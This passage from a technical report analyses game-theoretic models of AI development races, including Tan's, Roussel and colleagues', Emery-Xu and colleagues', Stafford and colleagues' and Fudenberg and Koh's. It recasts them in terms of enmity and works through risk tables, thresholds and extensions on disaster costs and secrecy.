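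Deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player therefore wants to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/π.

Suppose I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 50. A player deploys once the prize exceeds 12.5, but can expect to gain from deployment only if the prize exceeds 25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If D rises to 500, the upper end rises to 137.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5, so the region grows but the players act the same. Tan concludes that a worse disaster does not deter a race.

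In the racing-to-the-precipice model, by contrast, a worse disaster lowers enmity and makes developers more careful. The two models differ in what a player gives up to get ahead. Tan compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy now, and assumes that the two systems are equally risky. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer gets ahead by making its own system riskier. With no information, the gain and cost of a small safety cut, ε, look like this in the developer's original units:

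gain = (ε/μ) × s × (own win − rival's win)

cost = (ε/n) × (own win − disaster)

The value of disaster cancels out of the gain, as it does in Tan's comparison, but it remains in the cost. Tan lets safety improve with time, so both players would face less risk if they waited, and they would value the delay more if the disaster were worse. But Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, so the cancellation applies to a player that is sure its rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. It is much weaker evidence about races in which both sides could still slow down.

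The saviour premium appears when a player thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The loss from disaster, D, then no longer cancels out, and deploying first is worth an extra D times the difference between the two probabilities. If the player thinks its own system has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.7 chance, the premium is 5 when D is 50, and the prize needed to trigger deployment falls from 12.5 to 6.25. When D is 100, the prize needed falls to zero, and the player would deploy a worthless system just to keep its rival from deploying. In Tan's model, the players that fear disaster most are therefore in the greatest hurry to deploy, and Tan says this describes the heads of several AI companies.

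Tan's saviour isn't benevolent, since it gains nothing from a rival's safe success, and the premium comes on top of an ordinary desire for the prize. More importantly, a worse disaster only strengthens its motive to beat a careless rival, because it doesn't have to cut its safety to deploy before a rival that is ready at the same moment. For the benevolent developer in the earlier derivation, a worse disaster strengthens that motive too, but it increases the expected loss from cutting its own safety in the same proportion, so effective enmity stays at 1 − k.

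This matters for predictions about warning shots, which are serious but limited AI accidents. Tan expects that such an accident would do little to slow a race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, and that it would speed up a race between players who each thought themselves safer. In the racing-to-the-precipice model, an accident that made disaster look worse would never speed up the race. It would slow developers with some ordinary enmity and have no effect on purely benevolent ones. Which prediction is better depends on whether developers gain their lead by skimping on safety or are racing to release systems whose risks are already fixed.

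Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to give the loser a share of the prize, which lowers enmity in the same way as a windfall clause. In the example with D = 50, a share of one third would delay deployment until the two players together could expect to gain from it. The second is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay a penalty of 2D. Tan admits that nobody could put up collateral worth twice the damage from a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller sums would still help. With this penalty, a developer loses more from a disaster it causes than from one a rival causes. This adds a fourth outcome, so a single ratio can no longer describe the developer's values.

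### A moratorium model rewritten with enmity

Roussel and colleagues separate two of the sources of enmity that the ratio combines. Their winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1 and covers hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how fast a win becomes military superiority. Their C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, and it can be any size. The appendix to their paper gives a payoff of 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a rival's safe win and −C for catastrophe. Putting these into the ratio gives

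e = W/(1 + C).

The original model already covers a C above 1, where disaster outweighs the benefit of winning, although Roussel and colleagues present this case as a departure from it. For example, if W is 1 and C is 9, then e = W/(1 + C) = 0.1. Each of the four thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' appendix can be rearranged so that W and C appear only in this ratio, so halving the winner's advantage has the same effect as doubling 1 + C. Having two parameters is still useful for thinking about remedies, since diplomacy might change W and research on the danger might change C.

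The new element is that each state chooses either to pause, with a safety level of 1, or to race, with a safety level of 0.85. Luck partly determines who wins, but racing against a paused rival improves a state's odds. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. At the lower of the two uncertainty levels plotted in the paper, its formulas imply that a state will pause if its rival pauses and enmity, e, is below about 0.193/q. It will pause even if its rival races when e is below about 0.051/q.

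These thresholds produce four strategic worlds, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption (both race), Trust (either both pause or both race), Subversion (the leader pauses and the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The next table shows where they fall.

| Enmity (e) | Evenly matched states | Leader with a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.51 | Preemption | Preemption |
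| 0.39 to 0.51 | Preemption | Subversion |
| 0.21 to 0.39 | Trust | Subversion |
| 0.10 to 0.21 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| Below 0.10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Subversion arises because a strong leader has little to gain from racing, while a laggard risks little by racing because it is likely to lose anyway. For evenly matched states that value a rival's win at 0 (W = 1), the boundary between Preemption and Trust is at a C of about 1.6, and the boundary between Trust and Safe Harmony is at about 8.9.

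Roussel and colleagues defend the yes-or-no choice by arguing that governments decide in coarse steps, but the choice has large effects on the results. Suppose two evenly matched states could choose any safety level s in the same contest. A small cut, ε, would raise a state's chance of winning by 2.5ε, and each win is worth es more than a loss. The cut would also lower the state's expected payoff by ε/2, so each state settles on a safety level of 0.2/e, or on total safety if e is below 0.2.

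At e = 0.3, a mutual pause is stable if the only alternative is to race at a safety level of 0.85, but not if states can make smaller cuts to safety. A state expects a payoff of 0.85 if both pause and about 0.82 if it races alone. If it could cut its safety level by 0.05, it would expect about 0.856, slightly more than from pausing. Its rival has the same incentive, so both end up at a safety level of 0.67, where the risk is 33 percent, compared with zero under the mutual pause.

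At e = 0.15 the yes-or-no choice has the opposite effect. States that could choose any safety level would both choose total safety. With only two options, they can also get stuck in a mutual race with a 15 percent risk, because a state that raises its safety level from 0.85 to 1 loses too much speed if its rival keeps racing. The Trust world, with its two stable outcomes, therefore results from the limited choice as well as the payoffs. It disappears in the contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where states can choose any safety level.

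A binary choice may still be the right way to model a treaty. If inspectors could detect any work at all on superintelligence, a state would have to choose between complying fully and breaking out. Without such inspections, the stability of the pause at e = 0.3 is doubtful.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers, but in their equations it determines both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. Raising the figure to 30 percent makes the race more dangerous and a mutual pause easier to keep, since evenly matched states could sustain one at any enmity up to about 0.63 instead of 0.39. It also makes a unilateral pause harder to justify, since a mutual race would remain stable down to an enmity of about 0.04 instead of 0.10.

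As in Abraham and colleagues' game, somebody wins even when both sides hold back, but here the win is completely safe. A permanent ban would be another outcome with its own payoff, and the thresholds don't apply to it.

### When a rival's victory is worse than disaster

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They took it to mean that losing to an adversary seemed worse than risking nuclear war, and warned that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Such attitudes don't require extreme enmity. An official who would accept a 10 percent risk of disaster to avoid certain defeat needs an e of only 0.1, if accepting the risk guarantees victory whenever disaster is avoided. Taken literally, the slogan implies much greater enmity, with e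 above 1, because it ranks defeat below death.

Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it outside the scope of their paper. Roussel and colleagues rule it out by keeping W at or below 1 and treating C as a cost. It is easy to add to the original model, though, and the results below again come from this report's own extension.

If a developer values its own win at 100, a rival's at −150 and disaster at −100, its enmity, e, is 250/200, or 1.25. On the model's scale, a rival's safe success is then worth −0.25. However large the prize for its own win, e exceeds 1 only if the developer prefers ruin for everyone to the rival's success.

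With public information, a laggard that stays behind gets (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety level. This is now negative whenever the leader's system has any chance of working. If the laggard overtakes, the worst it can get is 0, so it would rather win with no precautions than lose. It can win this way whenever the leader's safety level is above Δ, the gap between their capabilities. The leader therefore sets its safety level to Δ, or to 1 if Δ is greater than 1, and the laggard takes no precautions.

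Raising e above 1 doesn't change the leader's safety level, so the extra enmity doesn't increase the risk, but it does change the laggard's motives. A laggard that drops all precautions can only hurt itself by making the leader less safe when e is below 1, but it benefits when e is above 1 because it then prefers a disaster to the leader's success. It would also have reason to sabotage the leader's safety work, though the model doesn't allow sabotage.

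When developers don't know each other's capabilities, the original formulas still apply above e = 1, and the risk keeps rising. These are the figures for two developers and μ = 1:

| Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% | 67% |

Above an enmity of 1.5, public information is the safest of the three information conditions. The model's best-known finding, that developers are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, therefore holds only at lower enmity. Developers without this information take fewer precautions as enmity rises. When capabilities are public, the laggard has already given up all its precautions at e = 1, and a leader that is well ahead knows how many it can keep without losing its lead.

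## How enmity and luck change the results of later models

In the racing-to-the-precipice model, the developer with the higher score always wins and runs its system immediately, however poorly it understands the technology. Two later models keep the payoffs but each relax one of these assumptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume the weaker side can win by luck. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let both sides wait until they understand the technology better.

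In both models, lower enmity never makes a race more dangerous, but making the technology safer or letting a laggard catch up can reduce the risk at one level of enmity and increase it at another.

### A contest that the weaker side can win

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the 2013 set-up, with two states as the players, and call a state's score its performance, k. But instead of giving victory to the higher performance, they use a logistic contest function:

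chance that state 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where exp is the exponential function. The parameter m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6, 73 percent at m = 10 and over 99 percent at m = 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology is an improved version of an existing one.

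They show that both states choose total safety as m approaches 0, whatever their enmity. A short calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows that this already happens at m = 1. Let p be a state's chance of winning. If the state lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, that chance rises by mp(1 − p)ε. Winning is worth at most 1 more than losing, so the state gains at most mp(1 − p)ε. It loses pε, because it would have won anyway with probability p and its system is now less safe. When m is 1 or less, the loss is always larger than the gain, so total safety is the best choice whatever the rival does and whatever either side knows, at any enmity up to 1.

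Above m = 1, enmity starts to matter. Suppose the states are equally capable and know it, so each wins half the time. Winning is worth es more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the gain from a small cut is (m/4) × es × ε and the cost is ε/2. The two are equal when

s = 2/(me),

with the usual ceiling of 1. At e = 1, the states choose total safety only up to m = 2, and at m = 10 their safety level is 0.2. At e = 0.5, they choose total safety up to m = 4, and at m = 10 their safety level is 0.4. Since only the product of m and e counts here, halving enmity helps exactly as much as halving decisiveness.

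As m grows without bound, luck disappears and the safety levels approach those of the 2013 solution, but the risk doesn't always rise as m increases. The next table shows solutions calculated from the contest function for the earlier pair with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, an enmity of 0.5 and public information.

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
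|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 65% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 76% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 86% | 50% |
| No luck | 0.60 | 0.30 | 100% | 40% |

At m = 20, a tiny lead isn't enough to rely on, so the leader gives up more safety than it would if it were. In the simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the average risk with public information likewise rises steeply until m is about 20, then declines slightly. They report that risk rises steadily with m under the other two information conditions, except where it is zero.

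Their historical example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the American and British governments thought they could build a bomb. The United States then spent heavily on the project, and went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried about igniting the atmosphere. This fits the model, but rising decisiveness may not be the only cause, because the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which presumably raised its enmity towards Germany.

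### Does luck make openness safer?

The 2013 model suggested that knowing a rival's capability could be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this depends on decisiveness (m). In their simulated race with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6, and safer below that. At every value of m, the race is safest when states know nothing about capabilities. They conclude that openness is better while research is still uncertain, and secrecy is better near the end of a race.

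The values of μ and e put this race on the borderline where, without luck, the 2013 formulas give the same 49 percent risk for private and public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues mark this point on the diagram in their August 2023 draft. Any difference between the two conditions in the simulation therefore comes from luck.

The switch at m = 6 may come from the formula for private information. That formula appears to treat luck as part of a state's capability, whereas the contest function applies luck to performance. More capable states choose more safety, which narrows the gaps in performance, and in the formula luck shrinks along with those gaps. The formula therefore overstates the benefit of a small cut in safety. At m = 3, for example, it gives a state of average capability a safety level of about 0.63, but that state would do better with more safety if every other state followed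 the formula.

The risks below are approximate and come from solving the game numerically using the contest function. The figures for private information use only five evenly spaced levels of capability.

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 18% |
| 4 | 0% | 23% | 31% |
| 6 | 5% | 36% | 44% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

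The published formula would give a risk with private information of about 28 percent when m is 3 and 43 percent when m is 6, which is why the curves seem to cross near 6. In the recalculated figures, public information is riskier at lower values of m too. If the recalculated figures are right, this simulation does not support the advice that states should be open while research is uncertain. Whether private or public information is riskier still depends on e and μ, even without luck.

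### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the models described so far, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. But a developer that loses may run dangerous tests during the race. To account for this, Emery-Xu and colleagues define the race's overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety level, with weight γ, and the loser's, with weight 1 − γ. In the original model γ is 1, while at 0.5 the two safety levels count equally.

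With no information, their solution multiplies each state's safety level by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), which equals 1 − e(1 − γ),

before the ceiling of 1 applies. The second form shows how the effect depends on enmity. When a state loses, its own poor safety endangers only its rival's success, which it values at 1 − e. A state with no enmity would mind that danger as much as a danger to its own success, so sharing the risk wouldn't change its behaviour. A state with an enmity of 1 wouldn't mind it at all.

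For two states with μ = 1, no luck and no information, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent at e = 1 and from zero to 25 percent at e = 0.5, but leaves it at zero at e = 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that risk rises in simulations of the other two information conditions. With public information, for example, they vary enmity from 0 to 1 and find that when the loser's safety matters almost as much as the winner's, a race can become as dangerous as possible while enmity is still low. With private information, they also describe a selection effect. Weak states become more careful when their safety counts even if they lose, so the most reckless states are moderately capable ones, which are more likely to win than weak ones.

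With private information, however, the effect can reverse when enmity is low, according to a calculation that isn't in their paper. Suppose μ = 1, e = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and there is no luck. If one state chooses total safety and the other cuts its safety by ε, overall safety falls by ε/2 whoever wins, which lowers the second state's expected payoff by at least 0.45ε. Its chance of winning rises by at most ε, and winning is worth at most 0.1 more than losing, so it gains at most 0.1ε and is worse off at any level of capability. Both states therefore choose total safety, and the risk is zero, compared with 39 percent when only the winner's safety matters.

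Their other extension lets states value disaster differently. If both states take the same milder view of disaster, the effect is the same as raising their enmity, so only a race between states with different views is a new case. With two equally capable states, an enmity of 0.5, public information and m = 10, each state chooses a safety level of 0.40 if both value disaster at 0, and 0.32 if both value it at 0.2. If one values it at 0 and the other at 0.2, the first lowers its safety level to 0.36 and the second raises its level to 0.35.

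The risk in the mixed race is 64 percent, midway between the 60 and 68 percent of the two matched races. The more cautious state gives up almost half of its extra safety, although its values haven't changed. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the cautious state as a democracy and its rival as an autocracy, but the calculation doesn't depend on the type of government.

### Waiting for a safer version

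Stafford and colleagues model a race between two states that unfolds over time. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait or deploy a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows.

A full deployment uses the most powerful version available to the state, and a partial deployment uses the version one level below. Partial deployment is less likely to cause a disaster, but also less likely to win. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and the race then continues. If both states deploy in the same period, the state with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win safely. Waiting carries no direct penalty, but the rival may win or cause a disaster in the meantime.

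The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing, −1 for a disaster and −q for a stalemate that never ends, with q between 0 and e. Adding 1 to each of the first three gives 1, 1 − e and 0, the payoffs of the 2013 model. The size of q does not affect the results, because some state eventually reaches level 3 if nobody wins or causes a disaster first, and a state at that level prefers certain victory to a stalemate.

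The condition that e is below 1 matters much more because it makes disaster worse than defeat, which gives a state that is behind a reason to hold back. Stafford and colleagues call the condition an important limit on the scope of their analysis.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* is marked as preliminary in its November 2022 version, so its exact figures deserve some caution. The Centre for the Governance of AI's page for the paper lists as its main findings that safer technology can be partly or wholly self-defeating, and that a laggard catching up can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

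### Why safer technology can raise the risk

The first finding is a case of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. In Stafford and colleagues' example, a leader at level 2 races a laggard at level 1, with an enmity of 0.3. They fix the chance that a partial deployment causes a disaster at 5 percent and vary the danger of a full deployment.

If that danger is below about 17 percent, both states deploy fully at every stage. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can do better by waiting, and the leader deploys only partially unless the laggard catches up. Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too, and both deploy only partially even if the laggard catches up. The overall risks in the next table follow from the model's rules and the values Stafford and colleagues chose.

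| Danger of a full deployment | Leader at level 2 | Laggard at level 1 | Both at level 2 | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Partial deployment | 4% |
| 18% | Partial deployment | Waits | Full deployment | 9% |
| 16% | Full deployment | Full deployment | Full deployment | 17% |

Reducing the danger of a full deployment from 25 to 16 percent therefore raises the overall risk from 4 to 17 percent. Further improvements lower the overall risk, because the states are already as reckless as they can be. But even if the danger of a full deployment fell to 5 percent, the limit in this example, the overall risk would be slightly above 5 percent, still more than the 4 percent when the technology was most dangerous.

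Each state becomes more reckless when the other does. If full deployment is safer, it is a better gamble for the laggard. The leader then has a reason to deploy quickly, both to win and to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

With an enmity of 0.6, the same rules give thresholds of about 30 and 34 percent, and the overall risk peaks at about 33 percent instead of 18. High enmity thus makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more reliably beneficial. Any improvement that starts from a danger below 30 percent reduces the overall risk, whereas with an enmity of 0.3 it has to start from below 17 percent. States with low enmity are more likely to be holding back already, so safety improvements can reduce their caution more.

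Stafford and colleagues assume that the states always reach the safest equilibrium available. In the first row of the table, the states could also end up in an equilibrium where both deploy fully once they are level, because each expects the other to. The overall risk would then be 10 percent instead of 4, and an improvement to 16 percent would still make matters worse.

The jumps are abrupt partly because a state can only deploy fully, deploy partially or wait. A slight improvement in safety can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. If states could adjust their caution gradually, they might offset only part of the improvement.

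Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider holding back small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or to work on the safety of a less powerful version of the technology that states might use instead. To follow this advice, researchers would need to know roughly where the thresholds lie, which depends on enmity. If states are already deploying the technology fully, withholding an advance would only leave it more dangerous.

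### Close races and lopsided races

In the 2013 model with public information, a close race is always more dangerous than a lopsided one, because the leader's safety level is proportional to its lead. Stafford and colleagues find that whether a close race is more dangerous depends on enmity and on what the laggard's technology can do.

A laggard at level 1 that wants to compete has to deploy the most powerful version it can build, which it barely understands. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version with more knowledge than that version requires. Catching up therefore makes the laggard less dangerous if it is willing to gamble while behind, but brings it into the race if it would otherwise wait.

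Whether the laggard gambles depends largely on its enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying a level 1 technology has a decisive effect, whether victory or disaster. Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the other parameters, this product has three ranges. When it is at most twice the danger of a partial deployment, the race is safe whether or not it is close. In the middle range, a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, and in the highest range the reverse is true. Either feeble technology or low enmity is enough to keep the laggard from gambling.

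The example with e = 0.3 falls in the middle range. When the danger from a full deployment is 25 percent, the overall risk is 4 percent if one state is ahead and 9 percent if the two states are level.

For a case of high enmity, Stafford and colleagues instead assume an 11 percent danger for full deployment, a 1 percent danger for partial deployment, and slow progress in knowledge. If a level 1 technology has a decisive effect in 14 percent of attempts, the laggard gambles at e = 0.9 but waits at e = 0.5. At e = 0.9, the model's rules then give an overall risk of about 41 percent when one state is ahead, compared with 7 percent when they are level. At e = 0.5, the risk is about 7 percent in both cases.

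Emery-Xu and colleagues' contest has a similar reversal, which they don't discuss. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on letting states wait. Equally capable states choose total safety whenever m × e is at most 2. A laggard facing a totally safe leader chooses total safety only if the product of m × e and the leader's chance of winning is at most 1. At m = 2, a race between equals is completely safe at any enmity up to 1, but a laggard that is far enough behind will cut its safety if e is above 0.5. It has little chance of winning, so it loses little by making its own system less safe. With e = 0.9 and a capability gap of 0.8, the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.76 and the risk is 6 percent. At m = 6, close races are again more dangerous, with a risk of 63 percent between equals and 25 percent at the same gap of 0.8.

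*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence that people take more risks when they are behind. In the experiment, 338 participants played companies that repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. When both players had just chosen safely, the one who was ahead was less likely to choose unsafe development in the next round. The effect was weak, and it reached statistical significance, narrowly, only when the analysis took first-round choices into account. The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance. Also, a setback in their game harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the main version of Stafford and colleagues' model harms both.

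Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help a reckless laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Either could work in their model, but they warn against a general policy of adjusting the gap, because helping a laggard that isn't yet capable enough to gamble could make it so. They think reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never raises the risk. *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

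### Results that depend on enmity

The table covers enmity up to 1. "Luck" refers to the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues and "waiting" to that of Stafford and colleagues.

| Change | Model | Is the effect on risk in the same direction at every level of enmity? |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity rises | Both | Yes, the risk never falls |
| States take a milder view of disaster | Luck | Yes, the risk never falls |
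| The loser's system can also cause a disaster | Luck | No, with private information it can make the race safer at low enmity; with no information the risk never falls |
| The race becomes more decisive | Luck | Yes with no information, where the risk never falls; with public information it can fall when m is already high |
| States learn their rivals' capabilities as well as their own | Luck | No, and the direction also depends on μ |
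| Full deployment becomes safer | Waiting | No, the same improvement can raise the risk at low enmity and reduce it at high enmity |
| The laggard catches up | Both | No, at high enmity it can make the race safer, if the laggard's technology is good enough (waiting) or luck matters enough (luck) |

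## Firms that lose only their profits in a disaster

In most of the models so far, the race ends when somebody wins, and a single number represents the result's value to each player. But a company that sells AI earns profits throughout the race, and the growth of those profits depends on its own progress and its rivals'. Falling behind may mean slower growth instead of defeat, and in a disaster the company loses the profits it would have earned afterwards.

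### Speed, safety and profit

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop AI continuously. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. Pacing means developing at speed g, so capability grows only as fast as safety.

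A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard, λ, is the rate at which disasters strike, and it may rise with the firm's distance above the threshold. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Racing adds α a year to a firm's own profit growth and subtracts β a year from its rival's. Development costs nothing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so equal progress by both firms raises both their profits.

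Suppose that g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. Each firm's profits then grow 20 percent a year if both race and 10 percent if both pace. If only one races, its profits grow 25 percent a year and its rival's grow 5 percent. If we ignore the danger, both firms do better when both race than when both pace. In the game of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, neither country gained when both accelerated.

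Profits in this model can shrink but never turn negative, so a firm would always rather fall behind than suffer a disaster. This corresponds to an enmity that is always below 1 in the racing-to-the-precipice model.

### When racing pays and when pacing pays

Suppose the hazard is constant above the threshold and both firms start exactly on it. A stream of profits that starts at 1 a year, grows at rate k and faces a hazard of λ is worth 1/(r − k + λ), where r is the discount rate. With r = 0.3, mutual pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or five times current annual profit. Mutual racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ), which comes to 6.7 at a hazard of 5 percent a year and 4.5 at a hazard of 12 percent. The two are equal at 10 percent. In general, both firms prefer mutual pacing when

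λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both pace. To a firm that loses only its profits, a 10 percent annual chance of losing the whole business is exactly as bad as 10 percentage points less profit growth.

Below this cutoff, a cartel that kept the two firms level would also race, so competition isn't what makes them race. At a hazard of 9 percent a year, the cartel would race despite a 59 percent chance of disaster within ten years.

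Above the cutoff, pacing can last, but racing may last as well. If a firm's rival always races, slowing down costs the firm 15 points of growth in the example, because its own contribution falls from 30 to 15 percent and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It keeps racing unless the hazard is above (1 − g)α, or 15 percent. The two cutoffs divide the model into three regions:

| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Is mutual racing an equilibrium? | Is mutual pacing an equilibrium? |
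|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10% | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 10% to 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% | No | Yes |

Fudenberg and Koh prove this for plans that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. When the hazard rises with distance, they replace the rising hazard with an effective hazard, a constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

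The middle region is a trust dilemma. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. The firm can race at once, or pace until the rival catches up and then race. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 per unit of the firm's initial profit rate, and delaying is worth 0.3396. Even this difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both firms racing.

The lower region is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms don't regret the outcome. Each firm can also guarantee itself the racing payoff, whatever its rival does. A firm that races from a tie is never behind, so its rival can't make the frontier more dangerous or the firm's profits lower than if both raced. No threat or promise between the firms can sustain permanent pacing, because it pays less than racing.

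### Payoffs with unexpected effects

The parameter β measures the harm a firm suffers from its rival's progress. With a constant hazard and visible capabilities, a higher β makes racing less severe, unlike higher enmity in the earlier models, which makes it worse. If β rises from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 10 to 5 percent and the upper cutoff stays at 15 percent. Each firm now gains more when its rival slows down, so it loses less from a mutual slowdown, but it loses as much as before from slowing down alone.

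Safety improvements can also encourage or discourage pacing, depending on what they improve. Faster safety research raises g, so pacing firms give up less growth. At g = 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall to 5 and 7.5 percent. A measure that only made systems above the threshold less dangerous would lower λ instead. Cutting the hazard from 16 to 9 percent a year would change the only equilibrium from pacing to racing. Firms that had been pacing at the threshold, with no risk, would then race at a hazard of 9 percent a year. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their model of states that could wait for a safer version of a technology.

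This assumes that safety hasn't fallen far behind. When it has, even firms that would pace on the threshold may refuse to wait for safety to catch up, because they would lose growth and still face the hazard during the pause. With the example's values and a hazard of 12 percent a year, a tied pair would pause only if safety could catch up within about five months. At 14 percent, they would wait up to about ten months. If catching up would take longer than that, they would race permanently.

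A firm with a lead has more to lose from a pause, since its rival keeps racing until it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh show that a larger lead never makes the leader more willing to pause and can make it less willing. In the racing-to-the-precipice model with public information, a larger lead made the leader safer. The results differ because any lead wins the whole prize in the precipice model, so the leader can use the rest of its advantage for safety, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model every bit of the lead brings extra profit.

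Cooperation between profit-seeking firms does not guarantee safety either. For some values in the middle region, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold, and both expect more profit than they would from pacing. This requires r + λ to be below α, so that a firm's profits grow quickly enough during its turn to outweigh discounting and danger.

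### Secret progress

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability at every moment. AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until the lag has passed, a capability produces no profits or danger, and the rival cannot see it.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before the rival can react. The rival then races too but never closes the gap, so the firm gains more by cheating when the lag is longer. If the hazard's upper limit is below (1 − g)α but high enough that both firms prefer pacing, pacing is an equilibrium only when the lag is short enough. If the limit is below this range, pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag, and if it is above the range, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag.

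For the example's values and a constant hazard, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10.5% a year | 6 months |
| 11% a year | 13 months |
| 12% a year | 29 months |

If the real lag is a few months, secrecy matters only when the hazard is close to the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator of frontier AI systems, such as METR, follow their research from inside. This would help only firms that already prefer pacing together to racing together.

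### Adding what a disaster costs beyond profits

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster harms a firm only by ending its profits. They note that if firms counted any of the losses to society, pacing would be easier to support and firms would race in fewer cases. They don't calculate how much difference this would make, so the extension below does so for a constant hazard.

Suppose that a disaster costs each firm its future profits and a further loss of L times its annual profit at the time. When both firms race, each loses λL of its profit a year on average, so racing is worth (1 − λL)/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing carries no danger and is worth the same as before. Both firms prefer pacing when

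λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β) / (1 + L(r − g(α − β))).

With g = 0.5, α − β = 0.2 and r = 0.3, this simplifies to 0.5/(5 + L). The 0.5 is the value of a year's extra growth, measured in years of current profit. The 5 is the value of the business that the disaster destroys, and L is the value the firm places on anything else it would lose.

| Further loss (L) | Hazard above which both firms prefer pacing |
|---|---|
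| 0 | 10% a year |
| 10 | 3.3% a year |
| 100 | 0.5% a year |

The cutoff falls by a factor of about 21 across the rows, although the technology, market and rivalry are the same in each. Whether a hazard of 2 percent a year justifies pacing therefore depends almost entirely on a payoff that the original model sets to zero.

A loss of 100 may seem extreme for a firm but not for a person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of GDP per person. Someone on an average income would therefore count their own death as a loss of more than 100 years' income. If a firm with annual profits of 1 percent of American GDP counted every American life this way, its L would be above 10,000,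 and the cutoff would fall to about 0.005 percent a year.

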